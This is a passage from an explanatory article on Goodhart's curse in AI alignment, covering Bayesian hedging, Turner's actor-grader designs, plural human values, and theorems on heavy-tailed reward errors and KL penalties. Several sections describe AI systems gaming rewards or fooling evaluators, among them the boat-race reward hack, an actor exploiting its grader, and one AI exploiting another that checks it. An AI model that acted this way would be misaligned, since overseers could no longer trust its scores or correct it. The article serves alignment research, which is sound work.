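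Worley's pessimism therefore depends on a forecast about how powerful AI will become and how quickly. A commenter suggested that the first AI to surpass humans might still level off far short of unlimited optimising power, in which case people would only need to control the problem well. Worley expected AI to improve too fast for people to notice and correct errors, and deferred to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the reasons. Without that forecast, the argument shows that results will fall short of what people want, but not that the shortfall will be harmful.

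### Whether Bayesian reasoning escapes the regress

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, was more optimistic. He proposed that an AI could avoid Goodhart problems by properly accounting for its uncertainty about people's goals. Demski had once made the narrower claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the regressional variant, in which a metric is noisy, but withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

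A Bayesian agent gives each of a set of hypotheses a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. The standard guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true, a condition called realizability. Demski doubted that an AI could meet this condition, because the AI is a small part of the world it is trying to describe.

If an agent never considers the true hypothesis, more evidence can make it more confident without making it right. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads one-third of the time or two-thirds of the time. The agent starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8, so the agent favours one of the two wrong answers by roughly 250 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, the typical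 difference is about 80, and the odds are around 10²⁴ to 1. Sometimes the lead switches between heads and tails, and the agent becomes nearly certain of the other wrong answer.

Demski thought calibration offered better protection against noise. An agent is calibrated if no systematic adjustment would improve its estimates. Suppose options with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5 on average. A calibrated agent learns to lower those estimates, and might then prefer options estimated at 0.989. A Bayesian agent with a bad prior could see the same results and keep making the same mistake.

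A commenter asked why an overestimate matters if the highest score still belongs to the best option. Demski replied that marking down a group of scores can change which option comes first. Another commenter added that an agent may use its scores for other decisions along the way, such as how much to pay to keep an option open. An agent that pays 50 to keep an option it values at 96 has wasted the 50 if the option is really worth −20.

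An agent can become calibrated only on the kinds of options whose results it has seen. A strong search favours extreme options, and the agent has seen few of those. Calibration therefore helps more with ordinary noise than with the failures Yudkowsky feared.

An AI that averages over possible goals can choose a ruinous plan even if the true goal is among them. Suppose an AI considers ten possible goals, gives each a probability of 10%, and scores every plan from 0 to 1 under each goal. A sensible plan scores 0.8 under all ten, so its average is 0.8. A ruinous plan scores 0 under the true goal and 1 under the other nine, so its average is 0.9, and the AI chooses it.

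Demski estimated that the true goal needs a probability above one-half to be guaranteed any influence on the AI's choice of plan. Call that probability w, and suppose that plans are scored from 0 to 1 and that some plan scores 1 under the true goal. That plan's average score across the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, is at least w. A plan that scores 0 under the true goal averages at most 1 − w, so the AI will not choose it if w is above one-half. By the same reasoning, the plan the AI does choose must score at least (2w − 1)/w under the true goal, which is about 0.33 when w is 0.6 and 0.89 when w is 0.9. These are worst-case figures, and Demski expected plausible goals to overlap a good deal, since the AI would have learned them all from the same evidence about people.

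Armstrong replied that the threshold of one-half applies only if true value rises roughly in line with resources. If losing something essential is a disaster, the true goal affects a plan's average score more than its probability suggests. In the example, if the true goal gives the ruinous plan −5 instead of 0, the plan's average falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the sensible plan scores higher. This works only if the AI already knows how severe the loss would be.

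Whether an uncertain AI hedges also depends on the shape of people's values. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) considers a slot machine with several levers, where the player doesn't know which lever pays and never sees the winnings. Suppose there are three levers, with a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being the one that pays. A player who wants the highest expected total should pull the likeliest lever every time, despite a 60% chance of winning nothing. Spreading the pulls evenly gives a lower average but guarantees some winnings, which is better for a player who mainly wants to avoid ending up with nothing.

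Another commenter under Demski's post suggested that the AI should check with a person first if a plan scores very badly under even one plausible goal. Demski agreed that an uncertain AI would investigate, but not that it would spend unlimited resources doing so. Eventually it would be left with goals that no available evidence could tell apart, and it would then optimise a mixture of them. Because these goals all fit the same evidence, they would give familiar plans similar scores, but their scores for strange plans would differ. Since there are many more strange plans, a strong search would probably find some that scored extremely well under most of the goals and terribly under one.

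Demski did not think this was inevitable, and mentioned another way to combine the goals. The AI could raise each plan's score under each goal to the power of that goal's probability, then multiply the results. In the ten-goal example, the sensible plan still gets 0.8, but the ruinous plan gets 0, because a score of zero under any goal with a positive probability makes the whole product zero.

The veto has drawbacks that bring back earlier steps of Yudkowsky's argument. Mistaken goals have a veto too, so a single absurd hypothesis that gives every useful plan a 0 would leave the AI unable to act. The protection is also weak when the true goal gives the ruinous plan a score close to zero but not zero. If the true goal has a probability of 1% and gives that plan 0.001, while the other goals still give it 1, the plan gets about 0.93 and beats the sensible plan. Demski expected the method to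 have problems of its own, and offered it only to show that there are alternatives to adding up the scores.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, returned to the question in 2023. In their *AISC team report*, they accepted that an agent whose beliefs captured all the available information about people's goals could not do better than maximise expected value, though its choice might still turn out badly. But they argued that no real agent would have such beliefs, partly for the reasons Demski and Garrabrant had given and partly because the best actions are usually very unlike the cases for which designers have much data. An agent searching for those actions must therefore rely most on its prior where it has the least evidence to correct it.

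A prior can also omit something altogether. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives the example of an AI whose target mentions only world GDP and human survival. The AI will not care about happiness, however it combines those two quantities and however unsure it is about their importance.

The Bayesian remedy still works if the agent's beliefs about untried options are good enough, and Demski left open the possibility that reasonable assumptions would rule out the worst cases. But the exchange shows that expressing uncertainty is not enough by itself. Neither Demski nor his critics measured how good the beliefs would have to be, or whether any existing system comes close.

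### A later argument from scale and society

The claim that alignment cannot be solved still has defenders. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, gives a version of the proxy argument. Training uses a finite number of human preferences, examples or written principles as a proxy for what people want. The proxy may not capture what they want, and optimisation can then break its connection to the goal. This part of the paper largely restates Goodhart's law and relies on earlier theorems and experiments.

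But Großmann adds other premises that don't depend on the curse, including one about V. Yudkowsky's regress treats people's values as fixed, so a perfect T would stay perfect. Großmann argues that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them, for example by making people more willing to let AI act on its own. A definition that was right when developers wrote it could then become wrong even if they made no mistake.

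Another premise is that rare failures add up. If an AI system fails once in a million uses, a million uses carry a 63% chance of at least one failure. The arithmetic is the same as in the table above, but these failures come from repeated use rather than a search for high scores. Reducing optimisation pressure might therefore not help, and a system could fail this often even without Goodhart's curse. The failures matter less if they stay small and separate, but Großmann argues that some could spread through copying or interaction between systems.

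Großmann also argues that several aligned AI systems can produce bad results together. The paper describes an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies cited for this claim showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies therefore support only the weaker claim that present safety training doesn't always carry over to groups.

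The paper also cites proofs that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary AI system will always behave as intended. These proofs matter to the regress because developers who could verify a repair would not have to guess whether it contained a flaw. But the proofs concern the hardest possible cases, and Großmann says that they don't make every restricted system hard to check, and that AI systems can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under limited conditions.

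## Objections that the argument assumes the wrong kind of agent or value

Yudkowsky's regress and most of the replies to it assume an agent that scores possible plans and carries out the one with the highest score. They also assume that people have true values, V, that the agent's goal may or may not match. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, doubts that a capable agent has to choose plans this way. Charlie Steiner, in the post series *Reducing Goodhart*, doubts that people have a single V. A more modest suggestion, from the discussion under Yudkowsky's entry, is to keep both assumptions but treat the curse mainly as a known weakness of machine learning.

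### Caring about a brother

In August 2022 Turner wrote an essay against the claim that any flaw in an AI's version of human values will ruin the outcome once the AI optimises hard enough. His example is his brother, who cares about him, though presumably not in a way that matches Turner's own values exactly. Turner thinks that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner values, though it might be bad for other reasons. He thinks the claim is wrong, because otherwise either his brother's care would have to be perfect or the future his brother created would be worthless to Turner.

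Turner developed the point in an imaginary dialogue with Yudkowsky, this time about his own care for his brother. He imagines living for a very long time and gradually becoming much smarter. If optimisation always magnified small errors in a goal, he would end up doing things his brother deeply regretted. Turner says he wouldn't, and his evidence is introspection. When he imagines being offered the chance to become someone who would harm his brother, he finds that he would refuse.

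The imagined Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected for care between relatives, so this feeling has been fine-tuned over generations. Turner replies that this explains where the mechanism came from but not how it works, just as a visit to the garage doesn't explain why a car is fast. The imagined Yudkowsky then suggests that people don't search hard enough to suffer the worst forms of the curse. When Turner asks what "hard enough" means, the only answer is that AI will not think like a human. Turner concedes that if he rated trillions of plans for improving himself and took the highest-rated one, the result might be worse than doing nothing. But he already knows that this is a bad way to choose, so he wouldn't do it.

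Turner wrote both sides of the dialogue, does not claim that Yudkowsky would endorse the half written for him, and has since called the presentation "somewhat confused". Introspection is also poor evidence of what someone would do with powers that nobody has had. Still, billions of people care about each other imperfectly without ruining each other's lives, which counts against the claim that every flaw in an agent's values is fatal.

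Turner's example is less reassuring about AI. Turner wants his brother to be happy by his brother's own standards, so if Turner makes a mistake, his brother can object and Turner will take notice. The AI in Yudkowsky's heroin example had stopped taking notice. Turner's example shows that a mind can have a goal that survives the mind's own errors, but not how developers could give an AI such a goal.

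### Wanting a thing and wanting a high score for it

Turner explained the difference between the two kinds of agent more fully in later essays. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, criticise designs in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and training succeeds in making the actor want high grades. The actor then values diamonds only as a way to get high grades. A plan that fools the grader would achieve its goal just as well, and fooling the grader may be easier than making diamonds.

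Turner and Baker illustrate this with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would rate as working hard. At first both versions of the boy behave well. But the boy who cares about ratings predicts them with a mental model of his mother, and he gradually discovers its quirks. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve the gym teacher score slightly too high. When he is much smarter, he finds that scribbling a certain string of symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes the model return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who values hard work has no reason to look for such a trick, because it would involve no hard work.

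Both boys score plans before choosing one, but they have different aims. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a score to find a fun day. He would be like the first boy only if his sole aim were to find the plan he would rate most highly.

The danger also depends on how many plans the agent considers. Turner gives the example of a raffle winner who can choose a book worth 10 or one of several widgets worth 1 each. The winner's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. The winner wrongly takes a widget about 3% of the time when there are two widgets, 13% when there are ten, 68% when there are 100, and more than 99% when there are 1,000. People usually consider only a handful of plans, so their mistakes tend to be small. Turner and Baker describe a researcher who compares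 three projects and undervalues one because of a bad mood. An agent that searched every possible plan would also come across plans designed to deceive it.

*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) argues that a sensible agent would choose not to make that search. An agent that can think about its own thinking can predict that it would be a bad idea to spend the next hour imagining a being that is trying to manipulate it. The agent can therefore leave those plans unexamined without working out the right score for each.

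Turner accepts that such an agent can still make mistakes. A correspondent pointed out that the boy who values hard work might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible, and die. Turner agreed that this would be the kind of overestimate the optimizer's curse describes, but said that the boy had not gone looking for it. He also thought that one part of a mind could fool another. For example, someone who wants a golden laptop might dwell on how buying it would help the economy, to persuade the part of themselves that wants to help people. Turner expects this to disappear as agents become smarter, but he offers no evidence for this.

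### Replies to Turner

A commenter objected that Turner had moved the problem to an earlier stage, because developers can also make mistakes when they give the AI its values. Suppose that during training an AI holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The AI might come to value pictures of diamonds. It would then fill the world with pictures, without any wish to fool itself.

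This reply limits Turner's argument to errors in U, the agent's own estimate of how good a plan is. An agent that values what its developers intended has no reason to exploit those errors. But if training gave it the wrong values, the error is in T, and the agent will pursue T as well as it can. The curse also covers errors in T. Turner and Baker accept that a superintelligent agent's values matter and that something else could go wrong with the boy who values hard work.

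The commenter also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular actor can't exploit it. The grader could examine the reasoning behind each plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that began with a search for the grader's weaknesses. Turner and Baker had already considered making the grader smarter along with the actor. They argued that checking a plan stops being easier than writing one when the writer knows how the checker works and is trying to deceive it. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent actor, and 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates and don't come from experiments.

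Considering only a few plans also does not help people much by itself. The commenter pointed out that a capable agent's two or three candidates are not random, so it matters how the agent came up with them. If that process has already picked out the most overrated plans from thousands, choosing among only three is not safe.

Even if an agent started with Turner's kind of values, it might not keep them. Turner thinks of values as many separate influences on decisions, each active only in some situations. One participant in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a discussion thread, imagines a person who won't pick up free money on Tuesdays because Tuesday is the day for not caring about money. On Wednesday this person will be annoyed and try to change. Long-term goals give an agent a reason to merge or remove such inconsistencies, and it might end up as the single-minded maximiser that Turner said it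 need not be. The participant was unsure how strong this pressure is or how hard the inconsistencies are to remove.

One of Turner's defenders eventually agreed that Turner's kind of agent was not obviously the more promising, but still thought it was on balance. The dispute depends on what training produces. Turner distinguishes an agent that seeks high grades from one that developers merely graded during training. For example, if people rate a simulated robot's attempts at a backflip, the robot may learn to do backflips without seeking high ratings. Neither side had measured how often training gives that result.

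### Whether people have a single set of true values

While trying to write about AI designs that avoid Goodhart's law, Steiner became convinced that the usual argument, that optimising U will go badly because U differs from V, was leading him into nonsense. Nobody can find V written down in a person's brain. To infer someone's values, an observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, which of their conflicting statements and actions to treat as mistakes, and how to extend their preferences to situations they have never faced. Different decisions lead to different sets of values, and Steiner thinks none is uniquely true.

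If there is no hidden V, "divergence" has to mean disagreement between interpretations of the same person, rather than distance from V. Suppose one interpretation relies on what a person says and another on what the person does. A familiar plan scores 7 under the first and 8 under the second, while a strange plan scores 2 and 10. An AI that relies on what the person does will choose the strange plan. That choice is a typical Goodhart failure under the first interpretation but correct under the second, and there is no V to settle which interpretation is right.

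Steiner's example of a hard case is whether people should have their brains scanned into a computer by a process that destroys the originals. Similar people might disagree about this, and the same person might answer differently after reading the same books in a different order.

Without a single V, shortfall no longer has a definite size, because the best available plan depends on how we interpret what people want. Harm is less affected, because if people are worse off under every reasonable interpretation, we don't need to decide which one is correct to say they were harmed.

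Many well-known failures are of this sort. OpenAI once trained an AI to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The AI drove in circles collecting the same three power-ups, while its boat crashed, burned and never finished the race. Steiner says this happened because the programmers were wrong about what the AI would do. He contrasts it with Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. An AI that maximised its score became very good at Breakout, although the score was also an imperfect proxy. Bricks further back are worth more points, so the AI tends to hit those first, even if people would rather finish the round quickly. This does little damage because the game contains no disastrous option for the AI to find. Steiner doubts that developers could restrict a powerful AI as neatly in the real world.

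A commenter replied that the lack of a true V makes the pessimistic argument stronger. The commenter treated Goodhart's law as an impossibility result, and such results are most convincing when they assume the conditions most favourable to the other side. If AI would fail even when people had definite values for it to learn, it could hardly do better when they had none.

But this depends on what success requires. If an AI only has to satisfy one reasonable interpretation of a person, then having more interpretations makes the target larger, and both plans in the example above would pass. If it has to satisfy all of them, the target is smaller and only the familiar plan passes. Steiner rejects the idea that values are an almost infinitely small target and that any miss is a disaster. If Steiner is right, an AI could succeed without finding the one correct V, but it would still have to avoid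 outcomes that people would clearly reject.

The problem comes back when interpretations conflict. Steiner suggests that people also have preferences about how others should interpret them. For example, most people would not want an AI to define "good" as whatever makes them press a "like" button, since the AI could then succeed by tricking them into pressing it. They would want it to treat them as people with beliefs and desires who sometimes make mistakes. But these preferences are also vague and sometimes contradictory, so an AI has to interpret them too, and could do so badly. Yudkowsky's regress can therefore still arise, although a mistake no longer has to mean missing a single target.

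### The curse as a problem of adversarial examples

Mind's comparison between Goodhart's curse and adversarial examples (inputs that fool a neural network) raised the possibility that better machine learning could remove much of the danger. A commenter on the Arbital entry made a speculative case for this. Suppose an agent maximises a friend's values (U) instead of one's own (V). The two differ, but the commenter's intuition was that the results would be much milder than a world covered in microscopic smiley faces. Two friends have learned to recognise much the same things, such as happiness and pain, and differ only in how much importance they give them. If that is why the results are mild, developers should concentrate on teaching AI systems to recognise things as people do, even in strange cases.

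Turner similarly compares two people fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects that each of them, if superintelligent, would make real diamonds, whereas an AI that wanted high diamond ratings would not. But to someone who valued only pink diamonds, a world full of white ones would be worthless.

How mild the results are also depends on what the agent has to give up. Suppose two friends care about health and company. The first gives health a weight of 0.8 and company 0.6, and the second reverses the weights. If the possible lives satisfy health² + company² = 1, each extra bit of health means giving up more company than the last. The first friend's best life has 0.8 of health and 0.6 of company, which is worth 0.96 to the second friend, out of a possible 1. If the possible lives instead satisfy health + company = 1, the first friend's best life is all health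 and no company, which is worth 0.6 to the second friend, out of a possible 0.8. If some company is essential to the second friend, this is a disaster, even though both friends recognise health and company perfectly well and value both.

Recognising things correctly would also not help if the developers chose the wrong goal. An AI that understood smiles exactly as people do would reject microscopic smiley faces, but it might still force people to smile. The adversarial interpretation does not explain the ordinary optimizer's curse either. The discussion on Arbital acknowledges that this curse requires only a large number of noisy options.

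However, it points out a connection between picking the best of many options and attacking a neural network. Researchers usually make adversarial examples by following the slope of the network's score. Drawing many inputs and keeping the highest-scoring one is a cruder version of the same search. The options can therefore contain adversarial examples even if every score is exact and nobody tried to make any.

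Another commenter was more optimistic about systems that learn from continuing human feedback. If an AI exploits a flaw in its reward model, people will rate some of the resulting answers, and developers can use those ratings to correct the model. Poor robustness would then mean that developers need more data. But this works only if the raters can tell that something is wrong and the damage is small enough to allow another round of training.

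*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers when one AI is likely to exploit a second AI that helps to train or check it. The risk is higher if the helper supplies the training signal, or if the main AI understands its own situation. It is lower if the main AI's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the main AI for hidden goals. The risk also depends on the main AI's capability and how much computing power it can use to find an exploit. This partly supports Turner, because the risk depends on whether anything is optimising against the evaluator. But when developers train a language model on human feedback, the reward model supplies the training signal, so training optimises against the reward model's flaws whatever the finished system values.

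## Theorems about the size of rare errors

Yudkowsky left open the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies. Mathematicians have since worked out some of them for a simple model in which an option's score, U, is its true value, V, plus an error. In this model, the result of searching hard for a high score depends on how rare very large errors are compared with very large true values. It also depends on whether the error is independent of V, meaning that knowing an option's true value doesn't help predict its error.

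### Three kinds of error

Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an agent finds an option with a score of 10. If the errors follow the same normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 1/(5 × 10²¹) as likely as an error of zero. If they follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, whose tails shrink by the same proportion with every step outwards, an error of 10 is about 1/22,000 as likely. If they follow a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails shrink so slowly that it has no mean, it is about 1/100 as likely.

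If the errors are independent of V, the option is worth the following on average:

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

This follows from how fast the logarithm of each probability density falls. When V and the error must add up to 10, the most likely split is one where both logarithms fall at the same rate. For a normally distributed V, that rate equals V itself. Normal errors follow the same rule, so the most likely split is 5 from each. For a Laplace error the rate is 1 at any size, so V rises only to 1 and error supplies the other 9. For a Cauchy error of size x the rate is about 2/x, which shrinks as the error grows. At an error of 9.8 the rate is about 0.2, so V reaches only about 0.2.

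With Cauchy errors, true value peaks at about 0.75 when the score is near 2.5, then sinks back towards 0. Further optimisation therefore does harm relative to that peak, but true value never falls below 0, the average value of an option picked at random.

Error that is independent of V can make a search useless, but it can't make the average result worse than not searching. Suppose an agent accepts only options that score at least 10, where the score is V plus the error. Among options with an error of 3, it accepts those with a V of at least 7, and removing the options with lower V can't reduce the average V of the rest. The same is true for every other size of error, and independence means that each of these groups started with the same average V. Picking the best of n options has the same guarantee, because it also gives options with higher scores a better chance of selection.

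### Heavy tails and light tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, set out to supply the conditions missing from Yudkowsky's entry. Their main theorem, which they proved in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, makes three assumptions:

- V has a finite mean and the error is independent of it.
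- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. When two such errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost certainly supplies nearly all of it.
- V has a much lighter tail than the error. Formally, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1.

Then, as the threshold rises, the average V of the options that pass it returns to the average V of all options. Kwa and Thomas call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

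Their proof considers the ways an option could reach a very high threshold, t. V could be close to t, but V's tail is too light for this to happen often. V and the error could both be fairly large, but with heavy tails, one enormous value is more likely than two large ones. V could be very low and the error even larger than t, which is rarer still. In nearly all options that reach t, V is ordinary and the error is close to t. The error's tail is so flat there that a slightly higher V hardly improves an option's chances of passing, so the options that pass have the usual spread of true values.

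Kwa and Thomas also proved that the average V of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that the error is independent of V and has a tail lighter than any exponential, and that V has a finite mean but no upper limit. Normal errors and errors with a fixed maximum have tails this light. Neither theorem covers Laplace errors, for which V stays at 1 in the table.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to calling a result "catastrophic" when it leaves people where they started. A company might read the theorem as proof that optimisation does no harm even in the worst case, and proceed without caution. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing one skill while it learns another. The starting point might also be bad. Alignment training could leave a model no more aligned than before,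 and a superintelligent AI that put the world into a random state would be a disaster.

Another commenter suggested averaging many independent ratings to remove the heavy tail. This doesn't help with Cauchy errors, because their average has the same distribution as a single error. Taking the median rating works better, since it is far off only if most of the raters make a huge error in the same direction. But human raters share many of their mistakes, so their ratings are rarely independent.

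*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies similar cases in which V has a ceiling. When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, harder selection raises V until it levels off. When the error follows a power law, meaning that its probability shrinks like a fixed power of its size, harder selection first raises V, but V then falls sharply and ends at its starting average of 0.5.

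During the fall, higher scores indicate lower value. Suppose the threshold is 10. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to reach it, and an option worth 0 needs at least 10. Power-law errors that exceed a minimum tend to exceed it by a fixed proportion. With the power of 3.5 that El-Mhamdi and Hoang used in their illustrations, these errors average 15 and 16.7, so the better option scores 16 on average and the worse one 16.7.

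El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimated how selective an agent can be before this happens. If score and value have a correlation of 0.99, the agent should keep at least the top 14% of options. To keep only the top 1% safely, it needs a correlation of 0.99995. These limits apply when errors follow a power law and value has an upper bound. With normal errors, the correlation among the top options stays positive but slowly shrinks as the agent becomes more selective. If value has a heavier power-law tail than the error, score and value agree almost perfectly among the top options.

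For log-normal errors, they could only run simulations, in which V rose, fell and then rose to a new high. They warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Log-normal errors are subexponential, so Kwa and Thomas's theorem applies, and V would have to return to 0.5 even after a second rise.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises the average of U minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope the reward model's errors stay small near the original model, whose answers resemble those the reward model was trained on.

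*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this hope can fail. If scores have a heavy tail under the original model, there is another model with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. This model almost always gives the same answers as the original, but very rarely gives one with an enormous score.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. In the new model, the error exceeds t with probability 10/t, and the model otherwise behaves as before.

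| t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000034 |

In every row the average error rises by about 15. Making an event more likely adds its new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased to the KL divergence. The new probability falls quickly down the table while the logarithm only doubles, so the KL divergence goes to zero. With a standard normal error, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

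Kwa and colleagues proved that if V has a light tail, then V, unlike the reward, can rise only slightly when the KL divergence is small. A model can therefore earn an unlimited reward while being no better than the original. This part of their work doesn't need the independence assumption, which the earlier post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* described as the weakest part of the previous results. But a small KL divergence doesn't limit losses if terrible outcomes have a heavy tail. The same construction can then make those outcomes slightly more common and lower the average of V by any amount.

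When errors are light-tailed and independent of V, the penalty works well. The best model under the penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(U/β) and rescales the total to 1. Since U = V + error, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(error/β). V therefore has the same distribution as if the developers had trained on V itself with the same β. If V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light-tailed errors, but the result requires error tails lighter than every exponential. With Laplace errors of scale 1, the average of V approaches 1 as β falls to 1, and below that no best model exists.

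The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad solutions exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, so V could grow too. They were more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a set level, as some developers do. They imagined a model that can adjust how good its answers are, how often it exploits the reward model and how large the error is when it does. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the model loses little reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse, and it can use the KL divergence this frees up to make larger errors.

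Developers can avoid the unlimited reward by capping it, but a cap has drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares, where real profits and losses have heavy tails. If its reward is capped in both directions, the AI has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing once it passes the limit. A smooth cap also doesn't change which answer best-of-n sampling picks, because compressing the scores preserves their order.

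A different penalty can close the loophole. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a proof by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that uses chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of how much more likely each answer has become. In the table above, this divergence would be about 100,000 in the first row and larger in each row after that. The commenter expected the penalty to help only when the original model is already capable, because the penalty stops training from making rare behaviour much more common.

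### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the pieces of text that language models use. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot, Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chatbot's text were both roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret because they had a heavier tail than a normal curve, including one outlier, but were still consistent with a light tail.

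Random sampling can miss very rare sequences, so the researchers also searched for text that fools a model. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, while the chatbot averaged 0.33. A chatbot that gave this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The same divergence is enough to pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers. At least among the sequences this search covered, Starling's errors were therefore far too small for the exploit in the theorem, which needs little KL divergence.

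This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers measured the tail of U, and a light tail there suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove one. They tested only two reward models and searched a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Their result seemed to conflict with earlier findings by other researchers that strong optimisation against small reward models lowers true quality. This should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the errors depend on V, though they also considered that their tests might have missed heavy tails.

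### What turns waste into harm

Selecting options that score above a threshold leaves people worse off than a random choice only if worse options tend to have a better chance of passing. Let p(v) be the chance that an option with true value v scores at least the threshold t. Selection changes the average true value V by exactly the covariance between V and p(V), divided by the overall chance of passing. If the error is independent of true value, p(v) never falls as v rises, because a better option needs a smaller error to reach t. Selection can therefore do worse than a random choice only if errors favour bad options by enough to outweigh this advantage.

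An unbiased score can do this. Kwa and Thomas posed the problem as an exercise, and the following simple example uses their method. Let the true value V of an option be normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If V is 0 or more, the score is exact. If V is negative, the score is too high or too low by V², with equal probability. An option worth −3 therefore scores either 6 or −12, which averages −3.

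| Minimum score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 6 | −3.28 |
| 12 | −4.23 |

Moderate selection helps in this example, but strong selection finds options far worse than a random pick. A score of 6 could come from an option worth 6 or from one worth −3 with a large positive error, and options worth −3 are far more common. The errors don't have a heavy tail, since their chance of exceeding x shrinks roughly like e^(−x/2). Selection can therefore do harm without heavy tails, and the theorems for independent errors show that heavy tails alone don't guarantee a fall below the starting point.

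Kwa and colleagues give another example of how fragile the hopeful theorem is. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Large scores then come almost entirely from options worth between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues put V's average at 0 in the limit, which seems to be a mistake. Options worth close to 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, and with normal errors this advantage grows with the threshold, so the average approaches 1. In either case, V's average stops growing, even though scores are unbiased and are more accurate for the best options than they would be with independent errors of the same variance.

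El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that selection can make V infinitely bad even if every option's error has a mean of zero and the same variance. In their example V is never positive, and the error has a power-law tail that gets heavier as V gets worse. The power is 5 for the best options, 4.1 for those worth −9, and close to 4 for the very worst. Each tenfold increase in the error needed to pass makes options worth −9 about eight times as likely to pass, relative to the best ones, as they were before. Options worth −9 start out much rarer, but a strong enough search eventually favours them, and an even stronger one favours options that are worse still.

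For jointly normal value and error, harm is easier to detect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, showed that the average V above a high threshold m is close to

m × (var(V) + cov) / (var(V) + var(error) + 2 cov)

where cov is the covariance between V and the error. They assumed that V varies more than the error, which keeps the result positive. Without that assumption it can be negative, but only if cov is below −var(V). The score and the true value are then negatively correlated from the beginning, so anyone who compared them on ordinary options would notice.

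Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "benign" when the score stops distinguishing among the top options but V still rises towards its maximum. In a "weak" case V stays below its maximum, and in a "strong" case it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a negative correlation between score and value among the top options, which can occur even when V ends at its starting average.

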